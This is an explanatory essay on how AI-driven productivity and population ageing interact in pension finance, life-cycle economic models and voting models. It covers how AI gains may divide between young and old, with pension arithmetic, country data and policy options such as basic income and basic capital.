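# AI, Population Ageing and the Politics of Sharing the Gains Between Generations

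## How ageing states raise and spend money, and where AI income enters

Population ageing is a rise in the share of older people in a country. It happens when families have fewer children or people live longer, and most rich countries have seen both. It strains public budgets because states collect most of their tax from people of working age and spend much of it on pensions and health care for older people. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal watchdog, profiles taxes and spending by age in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). In these profiles, children receive more from the state than they pay, mainly through schooling and welfare, workers pay more than they receive, and older people become net recipients again as their incomes fall and they use more health care.

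Artificial intelligence (AI) could ease that strain or add to it. If it raises output per worker, a smaller workforce can support more retired people. But AI may also shift income from wages, which finance most public pensions, to the owners of shares, property and other capital. AI gains, the extra income that AI makes possible, can take the form of wages, capital income, lower prices or tax revenue, and the form largely determines who gets them.

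The three main questions are which age groups gain from AI before any government acts, which gain after governments have taxed and spent, and how the result affects political stability. Direct evidence about AI is recent and limited, so many of the answers rely on evidence about earlier automation or ageing alone.

### The pay-as-you-go balance condition

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means this year's workers pay for this year's pensions. In return, they gain a claim on the contributions of later workers rather than savings in an account of their own.

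The arithmetic is short. Suppose L workers earn an average wage w and pay a share c of it, while R retirees draw an average benefit b. Contributions come to c × w × L and pensions to b × R. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by the wage bill, w × L, gives the balance condition:

contribution rate = (average benefit / average wage) × (retirees / workers)

If a pension is worth 40 percent of the average wage and there are 30 retirees for every 100 workers, the contribution rate needed to fund it is 12 percent of pay (0.40 × 0.3). With 50 retirees for every 100 workers, the rate rises to 20 percent (0.40 × 0.5). A government that refuses to go above 12 percent has to let the pension fall to 24 percent of the average wage. Keeping both the 12 percent rate and the original pension would require more workers and fewer retirees, with about 15 of those 50 retirees going back to work.

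Governments use all of these levers. Korea is raising its contribution rate from 9 to 13 percent by 2033, and Denmark will lift its retirement age to 70 from 2040, according to *Old-age pensions* by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Japan adjusts pensions automatically for life expectancy and the number of contributors.

The example is close to the US case. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) uses the same relation for Social Security, the US public pension. In 2025 there were 38 beneficiaries per 100 workers, and the old-age and disability programmes together cost a little over 15 percent of taxable payroll. Dividing that cost by 0.38 beneficiaries per worker implies an average benefit of about 40 percent of average taxable earnings. The report projects 54 beneficiaries per 100 workers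 by 2085. If the average benefit stayed at 40 percent, the cost would then be 21.6 percent of payroll, slightly above the report's detailed projection of a little over 20 percent.

A real pension system can spend more than it collects for years if it has reserves. According to the Social Security Administration, Social Security cost $1,609 billion in 2025 and took in $1,449 billion, and its trust funds covered the difference.

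AI can enter the condition through wages. If it raises all pay by 10 percent and pensions keep pace, the required contribution rate does not change, but workers are still better off. A worker who earned 100 and paid 12 percent took home 88. If ageing raises the rate to 20 percent, a worker who earns 110 also takes home 88. In this example, the 10 percent raise fully offsets the effect of ageing on take-home pay, and pensioners also get 10 percent more. Where the law ties pensions to prices instead, pensions shrink relative to wages and the required rate falls. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) similarly says that economic growth supports Social Security by raising wages and with them payroll tax revenue.

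AI also affects pension finances through employment. Labour displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines, leaves fewer contributors to support the same number of retirees. If the number of workers falls from 100 to 90 while 30 people draw pensions, the required contribution rate rises from 12 to 13.3 percent.

The condition does not include profits. An AI boom that doubled company profits but left the wage bill unchanged would add nothing to a pension scheme that relied on contributions.

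### Five countries compared

The old-age dependency ratio compares the number of people of pension age with the number of working age. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* counts people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 20 to 64. The table lists this ratio alongside public pension spending, from the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*, and total public and private health spending, from the OECD's *Indicator overview*.

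| Country | Aged 65+ per 100 aged 20–64, 2024 | Projection for 2054 | Public pensions, % of GDP, 2025 | Health, % of GDP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.8 | 42.9 | 5.3 | 17.2 |
| Japan | 54.9 | 80.0 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| South Korea | 29.3 | 84.5 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Italy | 42.0 | 76.6 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34.0 | 46.1 | 8.2 | 11.1 |

Korea, the outlier, is slightly younger than the United States today, but the OECD projects that it will be the oldest member country by 2084, with 122 people over 64 for every 100 of working age. Its pension spending is low for now partly because its pension system is still maturing.

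Pension figures need care because countries count different programmes. Britain's 8.2 percent presumably includes more than the state pension, which the Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts at about 5 percent of GDP in 2030-31. INPS, the Italian pensions agency, reported 15.3 percent for 2025, somewhat below the OECD's figure.

The demographic ratio can also understate the pressure on a country's pension system. Italy has 42 people over 64 per 100 of working age, but INPS told parliament that pension claimants would equal 76.4 percent of people in employment, according to ANSA's *Italy's pension expenditure 15.3% of GDP in 2025* (2025). Many Italians of working age have no job, and the OECD notes that Italy grants relatively high benefits at relatively low ages. The 76.4 percent figure is the relevant one for the balance condition, which depends on actual claimants and workers.

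Countries' health spending is only loosely related to the age of their populations. Italy and Korea spend the same share of GDP on health, although Italy's population is much older, and the United States spends about twice that share with a fairly young population. Britain's share has since risen slightly, to 11.4 percent in 2025, according to official data in Xinhua's *Britain's healthcare expenditure up 3.9 pct in 2025* (2026). The OECD (2025) expects public health spending in its member countries to grow by 1.5 percent of GDP on average by 2045, citing ageing, new technology and rising expectations of what medicine can do.

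Governments and compulsory insurance pay most, but not all, health costs: about 85 percent in Japan, just over 80 percent in Britain, 73 percent in Italy and 60 percent in Korea. Their spending comes to roughly 9 percent of GDP in Japan and Britain, 6 percent in Italy and 5 percent in Korea. The OECD gives no comparable share for the United States.

### Four routes from AI to household income

Wages matter most to people between their twenties and their mid-sixties. AI may raise the pay of workers it makes more productive and reduce the pay, or the chances of being hired, of those it replaces. Some older people depend on wages too. According to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*, work supplies 27 percent of the income of people over 65 on average, and around half in Korea. These figures are based on whole households, so they include some earnings of younger relatives.

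Displacement can also affect pensioners indirectly. Development Asia's *Asia's Graying Workforce*, an article by Asian Development Bank staff and consultants, warns that workers who lose jobs to AI may move into informal employment, where many make no pension contributions. Its warning that AI could displace up to 90 percent of jobs in East Asia and the Pacific deserves little weight, because it counts every job that AI does not clearly complement as at risk. More hopefully, the article suggests that machines that take over heavy or routine tasks could keep older people in work for longer, which would mean more workers and fewer retirees in the balance condition.

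Asset returns come as dividends, interest, rents and payments from private pension funds. Owners also gain when a share or a house rises in value, even if they receive no income from it. Across the OECD, capital provides about 10 percent of the income of over-65s and occupational pensions another 7 percent, but capital's share is more than 20 percent in the United States, Korea and Denmark, and more than 40 percent in Canada. People near or past retirement have had longer to save, so asset returns tend to benefit them more than the young, and the rich among them more than the rest.

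Lower prices benefit everyone who buys what AI makes cheaper, though this argument rests more on reasoning than on data. Older people spend heavily on care, which depends on human labour. The Office for Budget Responsibility assumes that productivity in health care will keep growing more slowly than in the wider economy. If AI cuts the cost of software and legal advice but not of nursing, a frail 85-year-old gains less than a 30-year-old. The gain is smaller still for someone whose pension rises with prices, because slower inflation means a smaller annual increase.

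The gains from AI reach retired people mainly through the public budget. Public transfers make up 56 percent of the income of over-65s on average, and around 80 percent in Austria, Belgium, Finland, France and Luxembourg. A retired Belgian will therefore feel an AI boom mainly through what the state collects and chooses to pay out, while a Korean of the same age may feel it first in the labour market. Children also depend on the budget, through schools and family benefits, and workers can gain if governments use new revenue to cut taxes.

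How much revenue AI brings in depends on whether its gains take the form of wages or profits. American pensions cost 5.3 percent of GDP but over 15 percent of taxable payroll, which implies that taxable payroll is only about 35 percent of GDP. It excludes all profits, as well as earnings above a ceiling. Other countries draw on a wider base. Italy, for example, funds at least a quarter of its pension spending from sources other than contributions, according to the OECD. But general taxation does not entirely solve the problem. The Office for Budget Responsibility warns that AI could shift British income from labour to profits, which the state taxes more lightly, so that receipts would grow more slowly than output.

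Interest on government debt also competes with spending on pensioners and schoolchildren. The US Congressional Budget Office expects net interest on federal debt to reach 3.8 percent of GDP by 2030, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Age effects and cohort effects

A gap between old and young in a single year can reflect an age effect, a cohort effect, or both. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. People in their seventies, for example, generally earn less and see doctors more often than people in their forties, whenever they were born. A cohort effect is shared by people born in the same period and stays with them as they grow older. Since age is the current year minus the year of birth, researchers cannot separate the two effects using a survey from a single year. They have to compare people born at different times when they were the same age, and even then economic conditions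 may differ between the two periods.

Across the OECD, people aged 66 to 75 have 92 percent of the average income of the whole population, and people over 75 have 80 percent. Not all of this gap arises because people get poorer as they age. The OECD attributes part of it to the older group having worked when real wages were lower, which their pensions still reflect.

Pay-as-you-go pensions also give some generations a better return than others. When governments expanded them in the 1960s and 1970s, workers were plentiful, so retirees could draw benefits worth more than they had paid in. People who contribute now and retire when the workforce is smaller can expect a lower return. The OECD adds that savings-based pensions may be affected too, because a shrinking workforce can depress growth, interest rates and investment returns.

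How serious AI-related inequality between generations is depends on whether it is only an age effect. Someone aged 25 in 2026 may have few assets and a whole career exposed to the technology, while someone aged 70 may have a pension and a house. If that is only an age effect, the 25-year-old will acquire similar assets in time, and much of the gap will even out over a lifetime. But if AI causes a one-off rise in share prices before the young have bought any shares, they will pay more for the same future profits, and the windfall will stay with the earlier owners and their heirs. The Office for Budget Responsibility already includes a similar effect in its British tax projections, in which the large past wealth gains of people now around retirement age raise inheritance tax receipts by about 0.2 percent of GDP by the 2040s.

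### Market outcomes and political decisions

Older people can gain relative to the young through the market, without any government favouring them, if AI raises share prices and firms hire fewer graduates. If parliament then spends the extra tax revenue on larger pensions, that is a political decision and needs a different explanation.

This distinction can be hard to draw in practice. Israelis over 65 had 82 percent of the average income in 2000 and 107 percent in 2022, mainly because their pension system matured. Legislators had made many of the relevant choices long before. A growing pension bill may likewise reflect more pensioners under old rules or a more generous pension for each of them, and only the second is good evidence that older voters have won something new.

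The OECD finds little correlation across countries between population ageing and growth in pension spending. Italy is ageing faster than most countries, yet its pension spending is forecast to remain stable from 2023 to 2050, after reforms that cut benefits relative to wages and tied the retirement age to life expectancy. Canada is ageing more slowly than average but has a larger projected increase in spending than most, probably because it expanded its public schemes. These forecasts are based on current law, and a later parliament can undo an unpopular reform before it takes full effect.

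The effect of all this on political stability is the most speculative part. Martin Mühleisen, a former International Monetary Fund official, argues in the Atlantic Council's *As democracies grow old, it becomes harder to adopt sound economic policies* that ageing increases polarisation by crowding out public investment, widening wealth gaps between cohorts and giving older voters more weight. He thinks AI could relieve the budget but still worsen conflict if its gains go mostly to people who are already well placed. The argument is plausible, but it is an opinion piece, and the countries whose governments it cites as unstable, including France, have also experienced trade shocks, the loss of factory jobs and the arrival of social media. Mühleisen grants that those matter too, but does not try to measure how much of the instability is due to ageing.

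## Life-cycle models: how AI income divides between young and old

Whether AI gains go mainly to people who are already well placed depends first on how quickly wages rise after profits do. Economists study this with life-cycle models, also called overlapping generations models, in which simulated people of many ages work, save and retire. Each person starts work with little or no wealth, builds up savings and spends them in old age. At any moment, older people own much of the capital and younger people do most of the work, so a technology that moves income from wages to capital also tends to move it from young to old. The models also track what happens to the young as they age.

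This line of work began with *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), in which the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff modelled an economy of unskilled young workers and skilled older ones. Machines replace the young and make the old more productive. Young people's wages fall, so they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation then starts work in an economy with less capital and fewer skills, which lowers its wages further. Even though technology has improved, each generation can end up poorer than the one before, until the decline levels off. Sachs and Kotlikoff also showed that a government could avoid this outcome and leave everyone better off by taxing the generations that gain and compensating those that lose.

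Kotlikoff has since helped to build much larger models, and later generations usually do better in them.

### How the models represent AI

The usual starting point is a formula for a country's output:

output = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. If firms compete, the exponent a is also the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of assets. The rest, 1 − a, is the labour share. AI enters the model as a second method of production with a larger a, so production relies more on capital and asset owners receive a larger share of income.

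This second method produces more only where workers have enough capital. Suppose a rises from 0.34 to 0.60, and capital is measured so that both methods produce the same amount with one unit per worker. With the new method, a country with four units per worker produces 43 percent more, while a country with half a unit produces 16 percent less because the method relies more on capital, which is scarce there. Firms therefore adopt AI where capital is cheap and labour is expensive, and keep the old method where labour is cheap.

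In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) model firms in 17 regions that make this choice every year, considering the capital and labour each method would attract. They divide workers into three skill groups and run three scenarios for the US capital share, which was 34 percent in 2017. By 2050 it reaches 37 percent if past trends continue, 44 percent with "accelerating" AI and 60 percent with "transformative" AI. In the transformative scenario, American firms adopt the new method at once, Western European firms in 2022, Chinese firms in 2042 and firms in sub-Saharan Africa not before 2100. Because the simulation starts in 2017, these dates are more useful for showing the order of adoption than as forecasts.

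The productivity gain from switching is based on a single estimate. A study of French factories found that, with the same capital and labour, output rises by about 0.3 percent for each percentage point added to the capital share. At that rate, moving the US share from 34 to 60 percent would raise output by only about 8 percent with 2017 levels of capital and labour. Yet US output in 2050 is 90 percent higher with transformative AI than without it. Most of that gain depends on the country having far more capital by then, much of it from abroad.

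### Why returns rise before wages

The same formula shows what happens to pay. The table follows the country with four units of capital per worker as it switches methods and then doubles its capital.

| | Old method, 4 units of capital per worker | New method, 4 units | New method, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1.60 | 2.30 | 3.48 |
| Wage | 1.06 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Return per unit of capital | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

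Just after the switch, the wage is 13 percent lower even though output has jumped, because the fall in labour's share outweighs the rise in output. The return on capital is about two and a half times as high, which attracts investment. As capital per worker grows, the wage recovers and the return comes down. The wage regains its old level once capital per worker has risen by about a quarter, and is 32 percent above that level once capital per worker has doubled.

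How long workers wait depends on how fast capital accumulates, and in the global models it accumulates slowly. Firms in all the adopting countries want to invest at the same time, while households save less because they expect to be richer later. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), an earlier study with much the same model, found that these two forces slow the growth of the world's capital until about mid-century.

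In the United States, at least, labour income eventually catches up with its level in the scenario without transformative AI. Benzell and colleagues put US output in 2050 at $87.5 trillion with transformative AI and $46 trillion without it. Their labour shares, 40 percent with it and 63 percent without, imply that transformative AI raises labour income by about 21 percent and roughly triples capital income before depreciation. A good part of that capital income would go abroad, since foreigners own over half of the US capital stock by 2100 even in the scenario without faster AI.

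Ageing, by contrast, lowers the return on capital, because people who expect a longer retirement save more and a smaller workforce needs less equipment. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) combines the effects of AI and ageing in a model with only workers and retirees, in which households also choose how many children to have. Better AI raises the return on capital by increasing demand for it, while longer lives lower the return by increasing the supply of savings. Yango proves that these effects do not depend on the form of people's preferences. AI also raises fertility slightly because families are richer, while longer lives reduce it because households put more time and money towards retirement.

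Wages rise in Yango's main case because AI complements labour overall. If firms can substitute AI for workers easily enough, wages and fertility fall instead. Yango considers this implausible because substitution would have to be much easier than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates offer only modest reassurance, since past machines may be a poor guide to AI that can do most of a job. The model is also of limited use for studying how profits are divided by age, because Yango assigns firms' dividends to people of working age, so retirees gain only through the return on their savings.

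### Income at 25, 45 and 65

*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, written by Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), addresses the division by age more directly. The economists use a small open economy model, in which each country is too small to affect the world cost of capital. They find that the shift of income towards capital favours older households with assets over younger workers who live mainly on their wages. High-skilled workers also gain more than others, because they work well with the new, capital-intensive technology.

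*国际货币基金组织：AI能对冲老龄化，却可能让财富向老年人集中* (周, 2026), an article by the journalist Zhou Yanzhi for the Chinese news site Guancha, describes the results more fully. The simulated people start work at 21, live to 100 at most and belong to one of three skill groups. In the three scenarios, AI makes the capital share grow at two, five or ten times its past rate in the United States. The IMF economists regard the twofold case as relatively easy to reach and the tenfold case as an upper bound.

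They then compare total income, including wages, capital income and pensions, at ages 25, 45 and 65. According to 周, the older group generally gains sooner and more in every scenario and country. The extra income comes mostly from wages at 25 and 45, while more of it comes from capital at 65. Faster AI widens the gap because it raises demand for investment, and so the return on existing savings. Low- and middle-skilled workers' wages may even fall for a time. Without amounts for each age, the size of the gap is hard to judge.

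The choice of 65 probably makes the old look better placed than they are. In life-cycle models, people usually have the most wealth around retirement and run it down afterwards. An 85-year-old who has spent most of their savings would gain much less from a higher return and depend more on how the state adjusts pensions.

In *Asia's New Growth Challenge*, Krishna Srinivasan (2026), director of the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, writes that a shrinking population could take about 0.3 percentage points a year off Asian growth by 2050, while AI and related technologies could add between 0.2 and 1 point. The largest gains would go to economies with skilled workers and plenty of capital, including Japan and Korea, which are also ageing fast. These countries could therefore have enough extra output to compensate younger workers.

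Che and colleagues find that redistribution can narrow the gaps between ages and skill groups, but with some loss of efficiency, and that this trade-off depends on a country's public finances and age structure. A country with an older population has fewer workers to tax for each person it supports. Taxing capital instead may drive investment away, which matters a great deal when a country's gains depend on attracting it.

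### Pension costs with transformative AI

Benzell and colleagues also examine what happens when the state divides the gains. They assume that the average pension stays at its 2017 ratio to national income per head, so pensioners benefit when profits grow even if they own no shares. Payroll taxes, which fall only on wages, pay for a fixed part of the pension bill. The table compares their results with and without transformative AI, using the United Nations' 2024 population projections.

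| | Past trends continue | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| World return to capital, 2050 | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| World return to capital, 2100 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| World output, 2050 (2017 dollars) | $322 trillion | $328 trillion |
| US payroll tax rate, 2050 | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| US payroll tax rate, 2100 | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| US personal taxes as a share of income, 2100 | 47.0% | 25.9% |

The payroll rate rises because pay-as-you-go contributions must cover pensions, and wages shrink relative to income per head when the labour share falls from 63 to 40 percent. A pension tied to income per head then costs 57 percent more relative to wages, which alone would raise a rate of 28.2 percent to about 44 percent. The simulated rate is only 37.5 percent, probably because much of the extra profit belongs to foreigners and does not count towards American income per head. If pensions followed wages instead,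 the rate would stay near 28 percent, but retirees without savings would not share in the growth in capital income.

Workers still gain after tax. The output figures for 2100 imply that labour income is about 37 percent higher with transformative AI. If workers bear the whole payroll tax, a worker who pays it on all their earnings keeps a gain of about 19 percent, and the rest of the rise in pay goes to pensions.

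The last row of the table looks so favourable because other personal taxes fall in the model. That row leaves out corporate tax, which raises far more when profits are 60 percent of output. Personal tax burdens do fall, as Benzell and colleagues say, but part of the tax burden has moved to companies. In practice, this requires governments to keep collecting corporate tax from businesses that could invest elsewhere.

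Western Europe is in a harder position, because combined tax rates on labour there would approach or exceed 100 percent unless governments cut benefits to hold down payroll rates. China would face the same problem before its firms adopt the new technology, when it has the costs of ageing but not yet the gains from AI. Benzell and colleagues conclude that taxes on consumption or capital will need to help fund pensions. Either tax would also shift some of the cost from young to old, because retired people spend money and own assets but mostly do not earn wages.

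Economists disagree about whether returns would fall without AI. Benzell and colleagues expect the world return to drop from 5.9 percent in 2017 to 1.6 percent in 2100, because an ageing world saves a great deal and has fewer workers to equip. Adrien Auclert and colleagues (2025) conclude that the return will be higher in 2100 than it is today. According to Benzell and colleagues, Auclert's team treats the return as depending on whether demand for assets grows faster than supply, and finds that the United States could greatly expand transfers to older people without affecting the return.

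Benzell and colleagues object that this analysis compares long-run equilibria, although the transition between them can take many decades, and that it treats the United States as only partly open to foreign capital. They also deny that government debt is a well-defined economic quantity. This last objection has some merit, since a bond and a promised pension both commit future taxpayers to pay. But their model holds debt constant relative to GDP. If ageing governments borrow much more, they will absorb savings that would otherwise pay for machines and buildings, and the return will fall less than Benzell and colleagues project.

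The return that savers would have earned without AI affects how much AI adds to the incomes of the old. A rise from 1.6 to 6.1 percent nearly quadruples what a retired saver earns on a given sum. If the return would have been close to 6 percent anyway, AI would have to push it above 20 percent to do the same.

### Annual income and lifetime welfare

Benzell and Ye's results seem at first to contradict the IMF's. Benzell and Ye measure lifetime welfare, which combines the consumption and leisure people can expect over their lives and gives less weight to later years. In their main scenario, the US capital share reaches 60 percent by 2060. The faster technology makes a low-skilled American born in 2020 (from the bottom 76 percent of earners) 49 percent better off, and a high-skilled American born that year (from the top 4 percent) 70 percent better off. Both gain even though they were small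 children with no assets when the study came out.

Both findings can be true because they compare different things. The IMF economists compare people of different ages in the same year. Benzell and Ye add up the effects over the whole lifetimes of people born in a given year, including the decades when today's children will own assets themselves.

In a simple example, a 65-year-old has $400,000 in savings, a pension of $20,000 a year and 20 years to live, while a 25-year-old earns $40,000 and has no savings. AI raises the return on savings from 3 to 6 percent and at first does nothing for pay. The older person's income rises 38 percent, from $32,000 to $44,000, and the younger person's stays the same. Anyone comparing incomes that year would conclude that AI had helped only the old.

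Over their remaining lives, the young worker gains more than the 65-year-old, despite gaining nothing in the year of the comparison. If the 65-year-old spends the savings evenly over 20 years, the higher return allows about 17 percent more spending a year, much less than the 38 percent rise in income. Suppose the 25-year-old's pay stays flat for ten years, is 25 percent higher for the next ten and 50 percent higher for the last twenty, and the worker then retires on the same $20,000 pension and dies at 85. If the worker spreads spending evenly over those 60 years, the higher pay and the higher return on savings allow about 24 percent more spending a year.

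If the later pay rises are only 10 and 20 percent, the worker's lifetime gain drops to about 13 percent and the retiree comes out ahead. To spend the later gains in their twenties and thirties, the worker would also have to borrow against pay rises that are still years away, which few banks would allow. Without such loans the gain comes late, so a 30-year-old who feels left out of the boom is right about their current position.

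Skill can matter more than year of birth. In Benzell and Ye's main scenario, a low-skilled worker's average annual pay rises by $10,000 between 2022 and 2060, while a high-skilled worker's rises by $350,000. Lifetime welfare is more evenly spread than pay, presumably because low-skilled people also earn more on their savings and receive state benefits that grow with national income.

Benzell and Ye also ran a case in which AI strongly favours high-skilled workers, for example because only they can design and direct the new systems. Pay for the bottom 76 percent of earners then falls from 22 to 4 percent of GDP by 2060. All low-skilled people born before 2060, including children born today, are worse off over their lifetimes, as are middle-skilled people born before 2035. The young therefore do not benefit as a group.

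### Basic income and basic capital

Benzell and Ye tested two ways to share the gains. The better known is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to every adult. They set it at $5,000 a year and tried several ways of paying for it.

A UBI raises the welfare of the bottom 76 percent whether it is financed by the existing mix of personal taxes, higher income tax on top earners or a value added tax. Middle- and high-skilled people lose, and GDP is 2 to 3 percent lower by 2050. Low-skilled people do best when high earners pay, because they bear part of the other taxes. Raising corporate tax in one country alone leaves every group worse off, because investors move their capital abroad. This result follows largely from the assumption that capital can move freely across borders. Benzell and Ye note that corporate tax could be more workable if countries acted together.

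Universal basic capital (UBC) gives people assets, or helps them acquire some, so that they receive capital income too. In Benzell and Ye's version, low- and middle-skilled Americans aged 21 to 35 get $500 a year until 2030, and a penalty discourages them from spending their savings early. The aim is to raise their savings by about $50,000 each. This policy responds most directly to the age gap because it gives people assets before they would normally have them.

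The subsidy benefits low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009, but middle-skilled people and later generations lose. GDP is 0.5 percent lower by 2050 and 5 percent lower by 2100. Benzell and Ye attribute these losses to the taxes that fund the subsidy and to low-skilled people working less in middle age once they have more capital income. The extra savings do little for American growth because most of the money flows into the world capital market. A 5 percent loss in 2100 is still surprisingly large for a subsidy that ends in 2030, and these explanations do not make clear why the loss keeps growing.

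The welfare measure also makes the policy look worse because it treats making young people save more as a loss, on the assumption that they already save as much as is good for them. Benzell and Ye acknowledge that a reader who thinks the young are too impatient should give more weight to the extra assets and consumption that the policy produces later in life.

### Perfect foresight, a single good and full employment

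Households in the Benzell models know the future path of technology, wages and returns, so they cut their saving as soon as they learn that AI will make them richer, and returns rise early. Benzell and colleagues point out that if investors expected transformative AI, their borrowing against future growth should already show up in long-term interest rates. If AI takes households by surprise, they will have kept saving, so more capital will be available when firms want it and wages should catch up sooner. Assuming perfect foresight therefore probably exaggerates the early advantage of people who own assets. Households could also be overconfident, and those who spent early in expectation of a boom that never came would reach old age with too little saved.

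The models also contain only one good, which people can either consume or turn into capital. A unit of capital therefore always costs the same, and an AI boom cannot raise the price of shares or houses. This assumption strongly favours the young, who can buy assets at the old price and earn the new, higher return for forty years. In a real stock market, share prices could jump before the young have bought in, leaving the windfall with existing owners. But some older savers could lose, because higher interest rates reduce the market value of long-term bonds. Even with perfect data on who owns these assets, the models would miss these price changes.

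The models also have only one good, so nursing care becomes cheaper at the same pace as software. If AI lowers the price of care less than the price of other services, the models overstate how much frail older people gain.

The third assumption is that nobody is out of work against their will. Benzell and colleagues let wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one. In their model, labour displacement can therefore lower pay but cannot leave a graduate unemployed for two years. People choose how much to work, and some work less when they have more capital income, but the time they gain counts in the models as leisure, and so as a benefit.

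AI also cannot affect juniors and seniors differently in these simulations, except through their skill group. A 25-year-old and a 55-year-old with the same skill level do the same kind of work and differ only in how productive they are. Sachs and Kotlikoff's grim result in 2012 came from assuming instead that machines replace the young and help the experienced. If firms use AI mainly to avoid hiring beginners, the young could lose much more in the early years than the recent models suggest. Some of that loss would last, because people who start their careers late also start saving late, and would own less during the years when returns are highest.

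## Voting models: when an older electorate chooses higher transfers

Most life-cycle models take pension rules as given. Benzell and colleagues' model, for example, fixes the ratio of pensions to national income per head. Voters can change that ratio, and as a population ages, more of them draw a pension or soon will.

Many economic models of voting on transfers start from the pivotal voter, whose vote decides the outcome. If the size of pension people want rises with age, the pivotal voter in a majority vote is the one of median age. The models differ on what this voter wants, and some have no single pivotal voter.

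### Why middle-aged workers may vote for larger pensions

Retired people are still a minority of voters in rich countries, so they need allies to raise pensions. In 1975 the economist Edgar Browning explained why older workers might join them. A 50-year-old cannot recover the contributions they have already paid, so only future payments count as a cost. A higher contribution rate means 15 years of larger payments, followed by a larger pension throughout retirement. The closer voters are to retirement, the better this bargain looks, so a majority may choose a larger pension system than people would want at the start of their careers. Bacelar and Antunes (2019), in *Generational political dynamics of retirement pensions systems*, describe how retirees therefore want the highest contribution rate, young workers the lowest, and older workers something in between.

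To find the dividing line, suppose everyone starts work at 20, retires at 65 and dies at 85. The average wage is $40,000 and does not grow, and people discount the future at 3 percent a year, so $103 next year is worth $100 now. Voters are deciding on a permanent one-percentage-point rise in the contribution rate, which would cost the average worker $400 a year. With 0.4 retirees per worker, each retiree would receive another $1,000 a year ($400 / 0.4).

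In present value, a 20-year-old worker gets back about 40 cents for each dollar they pay, while a 40-year-old pays about $7,000 and gets back about $7,100. A 60-year-old gets back about seven times what they pay. Voters older than about 40 therefore gain.

With 0.6 retirees per worker, the same $400 gives each retiree only $667. The 40-year-old now gets back $4,700 for the same $7,000, and only voters older than about 46 gain. In general, if r is the discount rate and d is the number of retirees per worker, a voter breaks even this many years before retirement:

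ln(1 + (1 − e^(−20r)) / d) / r

Ageing also makes the median voter older. If all adults vote and there are equal numbers of workers at every age, the median voter is about 51 with 0.4 retirees per worker and 56 with 0.6. The median voter gains from the pension rise in both cases, but the share of voters who gain falls slightly, from 68 to 64 percent, because the break-even age rises faster than the median age. In a real ageing country, older workers outnumber younger ones, which would keep the share at around two-thirds. Ageing alone does not create a larger majority for higher pensions in this example.

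The example also puts no limit on the tax, since a majority that gains from one extra point gains from the next one too. Fuller models include a limit, for instance because high taxes discourage work or leave workers too little to live on.

### Coalitions of retirees and low-paid workers

Browning's argument depends on the vote being permanent. A 45-year-old who pays more now relies on voters 20 years later to keep the larger pension. If people think there is only an even chance of that, the break-even age in the 0.4 case rises from 40 to about 50.

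Tabellini objects in *A Positive Theory of Social Security* (1990; journal version 2000) that no parliament can bind its successors and that governments have repeatedly changed pension law. The model therefore has people vote again in every period, where today's vote has no effect on future pensions. Workers then have no reason to support the system for the sake of their own retirement.

Some workers support a public pension despite having to pay for it, because they care a little about their parents. Contributions rise with earnings but everyone gets the same pension, so low-paid workers pay little towards a pension that helps their parents as much as anyone else's. An average earner would prefer no public pension at all, because it costs them more than their parents' extra income is worth to them. With enough wage inequality, retirees and low-paid workers together form a majority. The model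 predicts larger pension systems where there are more old people or where pre-tax incomes are more unequal.

This mechanism is weaker in countries that link pensions closely to past earnings, because low-paid workers' parents then tend to have small pensions if low pay runs in families. It also depends on whether low-paid workers can benefit from the state in other ways. In *Positive arithmetic of the welfare state*, Conde-Ruiz and Galasso (2005) study an electorate that votes on both pensions and redistribution among people of the same age. Pensions attract wider support because retirees vote more uniformly than any other group and low-income young people gain from redistribution within the pension system. According to a 1999 version of the paper, redistribution among people of the same age depends on the support of low-income young people alone.

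### Single-minded retirees

Retirees may also have political influence out of proportion to their numbers. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003) argue in *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* that workers divide their political effort between their age group and their occupation. A young doctor may care about medical licensing and hospital pay as well as pension contributions, while a retired doctor can concentrate on pensions and health care.

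In their model, each group first campaigns to influence how much other voters care about whether its members work. Two candidates then compete by proposing taxes and transfers for each group. The old win transfers from the young, along with taxes on work that encourage the old to retire. Retirement makes them more single-minded, which further strengthens their position.

The model helps to explain why, under many pension laws, an older employee could lose a pension by earning a wage while a wealthy investor kept theirs. Among 73 countries with data for 1995, 75 percent had rules that encouraged older people to stop working, and in 89 percent benefits depended little or not at all on income from assets. Under such rules, retirees whose shares rise in value because of AI would still receive a full pension.

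The evidence that older voters are single-minded is more mixed. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin cite a finding that older Americans are more likely than others to let their views on pensions and health insurance affect their vote. They also note that only two of the 87 American lobbies on a 2001 list represented older people, while 48 represented workers. Having a few large lobbies may indicate unity, but it is weak evidence of how individual members vote.

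Another explanation, from Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin's *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, is that political pressure takes time, and older people give up less in earnings when they spend time on it. The same could apply to younger people who lose their jobs to AI.

### Why ageing can shrink transfers

In 2002, Assaf Razin, Efraim Sadka and Phillip Swagel argued that ageing could reduce taxes and transfers. In their model, a wage tax funds an equal cash benefit for every worker and retiree. As long as workers are the majority, the pivotal voter is a worker, who loses more of each tax dollar to other people as the number of retirees grows.

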